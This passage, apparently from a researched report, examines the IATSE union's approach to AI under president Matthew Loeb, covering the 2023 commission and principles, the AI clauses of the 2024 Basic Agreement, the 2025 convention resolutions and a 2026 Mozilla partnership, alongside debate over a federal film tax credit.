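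The main objection to the credit is its cost. In *Federal Film Tax Credit Could Cost Up to $50 Billion*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argued that Congress should lower taxes and ease regulation for all businesses instead of subsidizing one industry. His estimate is equivalent to $3.3 billion to $4.9 billion a year, and the bill has no spending cap. Divided by the MPA study's 143,500 jobs, that is roughly $23,000 to $34,000 per job per year. This figure is rough because the two estimates come from different models and the study appeared before the bill. Each new job would cost more if the credit created fewer jobs than the studios expect or mostly paid for shoots that would have happened anyway.

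Critics on the left also object that the credit would go to studios, not workers. The World Socialist Web Site cited poor returns on state programs, including 19 cents in tax revenue for each dollar Georgia spends on film credits. Federal taxes are higher than state taxes, so a federal credit might recover more. But these figures are a good reason to doubt Trump's unexplained claim that the government would get its money back "tenfold."

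By mid-November the bill had stalled, and its best chance was to become part of a government spending bill, according to Fuster (2026) in *Lawmakers Scramble to Pass US Film Tax Credit After Midterms*. Don Beyer, a Democrat who supports the credit and sits on the House's tax-writing Ways and Means Committee, called the chances of any tax bill passing before the new year "pretty low." The committee has since scheduled a hearing on film production and federal tax policy for 10 December, according to Yee (2026) in *House Committee to Hold Hearing on Federal Film Tax Incentive Next Week*. The hearing is progress, but the bill must still pass before this Congress ends in January, or its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will control both houses.

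## How AI reached the union's agenda, 2023–2026

In 2012 the new technology unsettling Hollywood was online video, or "new media." In *Working Together*, an interview with the Directors Guild of America, Loeb said it had "hobbled along" and wasn't yet as lucrative as people had expected. But he had no doubt that television, computers and communications were merging, so the union had to keep up with new media, "capture work" in it for members and insist that IATSE had jurisdiction over that work. He said new media might add to existing production, erode it or replace it, but "it's the business we're in." He also wanted to keep measuring its growth, and pointed to the auditing rights the union had won in its last contract.

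IATSE has approached AI much as it approached online shows, by studying the technology, claiming the work people do with it and pressing employers for information. But online shows needed crews, so if the union won the right to represent those crews, its members got jobs. An AI tool may need one operator where several people used to work, and a contract that covers the operator doesn't save the other jobs.

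### The 2023 commission and principles

Loeb announced the IATSE Commission on Artificial Intelligence on 11 May 2023, according to Below the Line (2023). It was to include representatives from across the union and specialists from universities and technology companies. The union asked it to study how AI might reshape members' jobs, and how contracts, laws and training could help share productivity gains fairly (IATSE, 2023). The commission had less than three months to prepare findings for the General Executive Board's meeting at the end of July.

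In his statement, Loeb compared AI to the arrival of sound and color in film. He called the commission part of the union's "commitment to embracing new technologies" and promised to give members the skills to adapt. He also said the transition should put the well-being of entertainment workers first. During that year's writers' strike, he told members that the union had to protect its jurisdiction and jobs while training people for the future. He had said something similar about new media.

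Comparing AI with sound and color is a little too comforting. Both gave film crews new work. AI may as well, but it can also do work that crew members already do.

On 5 July 2023 the union published *Core Principles for Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology*, which sets out eight principles covering research, education, organizing, lobbying, bargaining and other subjects. The union promised to identify "urgently" which crafts and locals faced the most immediate risk. It wanted employers to disclose how they used AI, and it wanted workers to receive fair pay when companies used their work to train AI systems.

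One of IATSE's principles is that AI "should not lead to job losses" but should complement members' work. In another, on bargaining, IATSE argued that employers have a legal duty to negotiate over AI's effects on working conditions, and that contracts were the best route because legislation "could take years or may never come at all."

In a brief comment, Loeb said the stakes were high for members in every craft and that the union's efforts were "already well underway," according to IATSE. Other officials did some of the most visible lobbying. Tyler McIntosh, the union's political director, met senior Biden administration officials on 30 June. In November, Vanessa Holtgrewe, an assistant director of the film and television department, represented IATSE at a Senate forum on AI and copyright, for which she submitted a statement (Holtgrewe (2023), in *Written Statement*).

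### The 2024 contract

Loeb later told delegates that AI became a central issue in the 2024 talks with the AMPTP. Jillian Arnold chaired the union's AI subcommittee for the negotiations. She was a video engineer and president of Local 695, which represents production sound, video and projection workers in Hollywood. The subcommittee helped the union work out what AI could mean for its members and their industries. IATSE hasn't said which clauses, if any, the subcommittee drafted, so it is hard to separate Arnold's influence from that of Loeb and the other negotiators.

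IATSE and the studios reached a tentative deal on the Basic Agreement about a month before the old contract expired. The union's first letter to members about the deal mentioned new AI protections, according to ABC News' *Hollywood crews, studios reach tentative contract deal*.

Those protections are in Article L of IATSE's *2024-2027 IA Basic Agreement*, which took effect on 4 August 2024. The article has a broad definition of AI, but lets studios keep using older digital tools, such as software for visual and sound effects, as they did before. Its main terms are:

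- Studios may use AI in production, including for creative work, and may order employees to use it.
- Employees who write prompts for an AI system or oversee it stay under the union contract while they do so.
- A studio can't require an employee to supply prompts in a way that results in the displacement of any covered employee.
- An employee can ask to discuss an order to use AI, if the production schedule allows time.
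- If someone brings a legal claim over an employee's use of AI at work, the studio must pay for the defense and any liability. The employee must have followed the studio's AI policies and disclosed the use, and the protection excludes gross negligence and willful misconduct.
- A studio needs an employee's written consent to scan their face or voice for a film, and can't make consent a condition of employment.

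The contract calls training the "preferred method" of dealing with the effects of new technology. A joint committee was to meet within 90 days of ratification to plan courses in using AI or preparing for another covered job. Training was already one of Loeb's priorities. It could help people whose jobs change, but it is less useful to someone whose job disappears if the other crafts aren't hiring.

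The funding for training is also unclear. The contract has only a bracketed note in place of the terms: "Discussion of funding mechanism for training through IATTF and CSATF." Both are industry training funds, and the first is apparently the IATSE Training Trust Fund that Loeb founded. He signed the contract with the note still in it on 3 November 2025, more than a year after the AI terms took effect.

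The union's access to information is weaker than the auditing Loeb valued in 2012. IATSE can request a quarterly meeting with each company, at which the company must identify significant AI technologies it uses or plans to use that may affect members. Up to eight union representatives can attend, and they must sign confidentiality agreements. The union can also request industry-wide meetings twice a year, but those cover only information already public. Article L gives the union no right to inspect a company's records to verify what the company has told it.

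### What happens when an AI tool could replace a colleague?

Suppose a studio employs a film editor and an assistant editor, both covered by the Basic Agreement. The assistant sorts and labels footage. The studio buys an AI system that can do this and tells the editor to use it.

The editor can't refuse to use the tool simply because it threatens the assistant's job. The contract lets the studio require AI, and the editor has a right to discuss the requirement but can't veto it. What happens next depends on how the studio uses the tool and what it does about the assistant.

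| What the studio does | Likely result under Article L |
|---|---|
| Makes the editor write prompts, then dismisses the assistant because the tool has taken over the sorting | The studio has broken the prompt clause, and the union can take the case to arbitration |
| Lets the editor decide whether to use the tool, then dismisses the assistant | The clause probably doesn't apply, because the studio didn't require the prompts |
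| Has a manager or an outside company run the tool | The clause doesn't apply, because no covered employee supplied the prompts |
| Keeps the assistant on this film but hires nobody for the job on the next one | Unclear, because Article L doesn't define "displacement" |

The last case may matter most. A studio can cut jobs without dismissing anyone by hiring a smaller crew for its next production. The union could argue that this is displacement too, but it would have to show that the studio would otherwise have hired an assistant.

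The contract's wording may leave another gap. IATSE told members in its *2024 Summary of Basic Agreement Negotiations* (2024) that nobody would have to provide prompts "in any manner" that displaced a covered employee, but the contract refers only to prompts "furnished by the employee." A studio might argue that this excludes prompts that a manager wrote and the editor pasted in. An arbitrator might well reject that argument, but the summary's wording would have left less room for it.

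Even if the union wins, an arbitrator can't prohibit or restrict the use of an AI system or its output. The assistant could presumably receive compensation, and perhaps get the job back, but the studio could keep using AI to sort footage.

The assistant has some protection outside the prompt clause. In a letter attached to the contract, the studios accepted their legal duty to negotiate over AI's impact on employees when the union asks. Many Hollywood locals already had contract clauses on technological change, and the letter applies these clauses to AI for the locals that lacked them. Temporary tests of AI systems in real working conditions don't count as technological change. Other parts of the contract might help if the studio gave the assistant's work to a manager or an outside company. For example, the studio must notify the union before subcontracting.

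The prompt clause stops a studio from forcing one union member to help eliminate another's job in one particular way, but AI could still reduce the number of jobs.

### Criticism and ratification

The harshest criticism came from outside the union. The World Socialist Web Site (2024), which had also attacked the 2021 settlement, wrote that members had gained "essentially nothing" on AI and that union leaders "simply gave way" to companies intent on cutting staff. The article also quoted Variety's report that members who lost their jobs to AI would be entitled to severance.

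Ordinary members' views are less well documented. Bleeding Cool's *IATSE Members Ratify Hollywood Basic, Area Standards Agreements* (2024) mentioned that "more than a few folks" had questioned the AI terms before the vote, but didn't identify them or explain their objections.

Ivy Kagan Bierman, who heads the entertainment labor practice at the law firm Loeb & Loeb, took a much more favorable view. She praised the union for making sure that one employee's use of AI wouldn't displace another, and thought this went "deeper" than the other guilds' protections, according to Loeb & Loeb's *How IATSE's AI Protections Are More Evolved Than the Other Guilds* (2024). (The firm shares the union president's name, but he doesn't work there.)

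"Essentially nothing" is too harsh, because union coverage for people who use AI, legal protection and consent to scanning are all worth having. Bierman is right that the prompt clause addresses an awkward problem, since few people want to train or operate a colleague's replacement. But the critics have a point about jobs, because the studios kept the right to decide whether to use AI and how much.

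IATSE (2024) announced on 18 July that members had ratified the Basic Agreement with 85.9 percent in favor and the Area Standards Agreement with 87.2 percent. Every local voted yes, whereas in 2021 the Basic Agreement had lost the popular vote. Loeb said the contracts contained "critical protections preventing misuse of artificial intelligence from displacing IATSE members" (IATSE, 2024). The union also promised a campaign to enforce the new terms.

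Loeb's description is fair if "misuse" means breaking the prompt clause, but members could easily take it to mean broader protection. The vote is also little evidence of what members thought of the AI terms, because they were voting on a whole package. In the Basic Agreement, that package included raises of 7, 4 and 3.5 percent over three years and more than $700 million in benefit contributions and streaming residuals. Someone who thought the AI terms were weak could still have had good reasons to vote yes.

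### The 2025 convention

Loeb mentioned AI briefly in several places in his report to the Honolulu convention, where delegates re-elected him. In the report, which IATSE (2025) published in its magazine, he told delegates that the union had known AI was central to the writers' and actors' strikes of 2023. He praised the AI committee's "admirable and difficult work" in the 2024 talks and listed AI among the issues that need international cooperation. UNI Global Union's media sector, which he has led since 2018, was promoting a "human-centered approach" to limit AI's effect on jobs.

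Loeb called production moving overseas a primary cause of the shortage of film and television work. He mentioned the strikes and the end of the streaming boom as explanations other people gave, and didn't blame AI. Catoline, a delegate, described the federal tax incentive as the convention's top priority and didn't mention AI in an account of the week.

Delegates nevertheless adopted three resolutions on AI and other new technology:

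- Resolution 6 calls for "strict AI regulations" to protect privacy, security and jobs, and for government incentives for employers to train affected workers. The International agreed to lobby for both.
- Resolution 7 asks locals to monitor new technologies, and members to report nonunion work, including any use of emerging technology.
- Resolution 44 supports human employment "whenever possible" and opposes training AI on members' creative work without consent, compensation and agreed limits. It also commits locals to seek the "most protective language" on AI in future contracts.

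Resolution 7 is the closest to Loeb's 2012 position because it treats new technology partly as a question of who gets the work. The more ambitious Resolution 44 came from the union's western district, which includes California, and passed unanimously. The Animation Guild's *Preview 2025 District 2 Convention Resolutions* (2025) described the reasoning behind it: research commissioned by IATSE locals had found that AI posed a "distinct threat" to entertainment workers, and many locals, but not all, had won contract language on AI.

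This suggests that delegates saw the 2024 terms as unfinished. But the resolution has limited practical force. The published text still refers to locals at the western district's convention, although its sponsors had asked for changes to make it apply nationally. The union also named no specific action that the International would take, as it had for Resolution 6. Delegates passed the resolutions, so they shouldn't be read as statements by Loeb.

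That summer the union also fought a proposal in Congress to bar states from enforcing their own AI protections for ten years. McIntosh's department organized members to lobby against it, according to IATSE Local 695 (2025), and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill. IATSE's lobbying is unlikely to have decided the result, given the large margin, but the union was acting on its 2023 commitment to political advocacy.

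### Arnold's appointment and the Mozilla partnership

On 26 October 2026, IATSE (2026) announced that Arnold would be its first Labor and Technology Intelligence Officer. Her job is to track new technologies and their effects on members' crafts, jobs and working conditions. Loeb said she would be "a resource and a voice" for members in both countries on public policy and workplace problems involving these technologies.

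John Lewis, the union's director of Canadian affairs, gave a more specific reason for the post. He said a company with crews in both countries might introduce an AI system in only one of them, and that Arnold could help protect members at the bargaining table. Arnold's help could be valuable because union negotiators in one country may not know what the company is already doing in the other.

The appointment gives the union a named official for work it had previously assigned to a commission and a bargaining subcommittee. IATSE didn't say how many staff Arnold would have or whether she would lead negotiations on AI, so it is too early to tell how much influence she will have.

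Her first major project to become public was a partnership with the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for trustworthy AI. IATSE (2026) announced it on 4 December. The two organizations will study how AI affects entertainment workers' jobs, working conditions, privacy and creative work, and develop practical ways to make its use fairer and safer. Ziyaad Bhorat, a Mozilla vice president, said that technology companies courting Hollywood had focused on studios and stars, while the real change would happen among crews.

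Arnold spoke for the union in the announcement, which has no statement from Loeb. She said the partnership would bring what workers know into the public debate and help create technology designed around them. The partners haven't published a budget, timetable or list of studies, but promised more details later. Independent research could strengthen the union's position, particularly because its representatives can't disclose what companies tell them in the quarterly meetings.

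### The next contract

The Basic Agreement expires on 31 July 2027, less than eight months after the Mozilla announcement. Loeb said after the 2024 vote that the union "must build on what these negotiations achieved." Resolution 44 gives locals a general aim for the AI terms, and Arnold's appointment adds an expert who worked on the last round. Both are useful preparation, but neither sets out bargaining demands. The union could ask for a definition of displacement or for limits on replacing workers when no employee writes the prompts, but the resolution and the two 2026 announcements don't include that level of detail.

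Consent could be another issue. The 2024 contract requires an employee's consent before their face or voice is scanned, but Article L has no such rule for training AI on their work. The union has asked for fair pay for such training since 2023, and delegates added a demand for consent in 2025. Loeb signed the scanning terms, but he didn't discuss consent in his statements on the commission, the contract vote or Arnold's appointment.

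### Has Loeb spoken about catastrophic risk?

Those three statements are about jobs, skills, working life and public policy. They also don't mention catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility that AI will cause mass deaths or escape human control. It is unconfirmed whether he has addressed it elsewhere.

The Verge reported in September 2026 that entertainment labor groups were urging people to pay attention to harms AI was already causing. Whether IATSE or Loeb was among them is unconfirmed. That position would fit the union's focus on jobs, but this isn't evidence that Loeb holds it.

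In 2023, an article from IATSE Local 695 joked that computers "don't seem all that interested in genocide just yet" before turning to AI's threat to people's livelihoods. Arnold was the local's president at the time. Loeb didn't make the joke, so it doesn't show how seriously he takes the risk of AI killing people.
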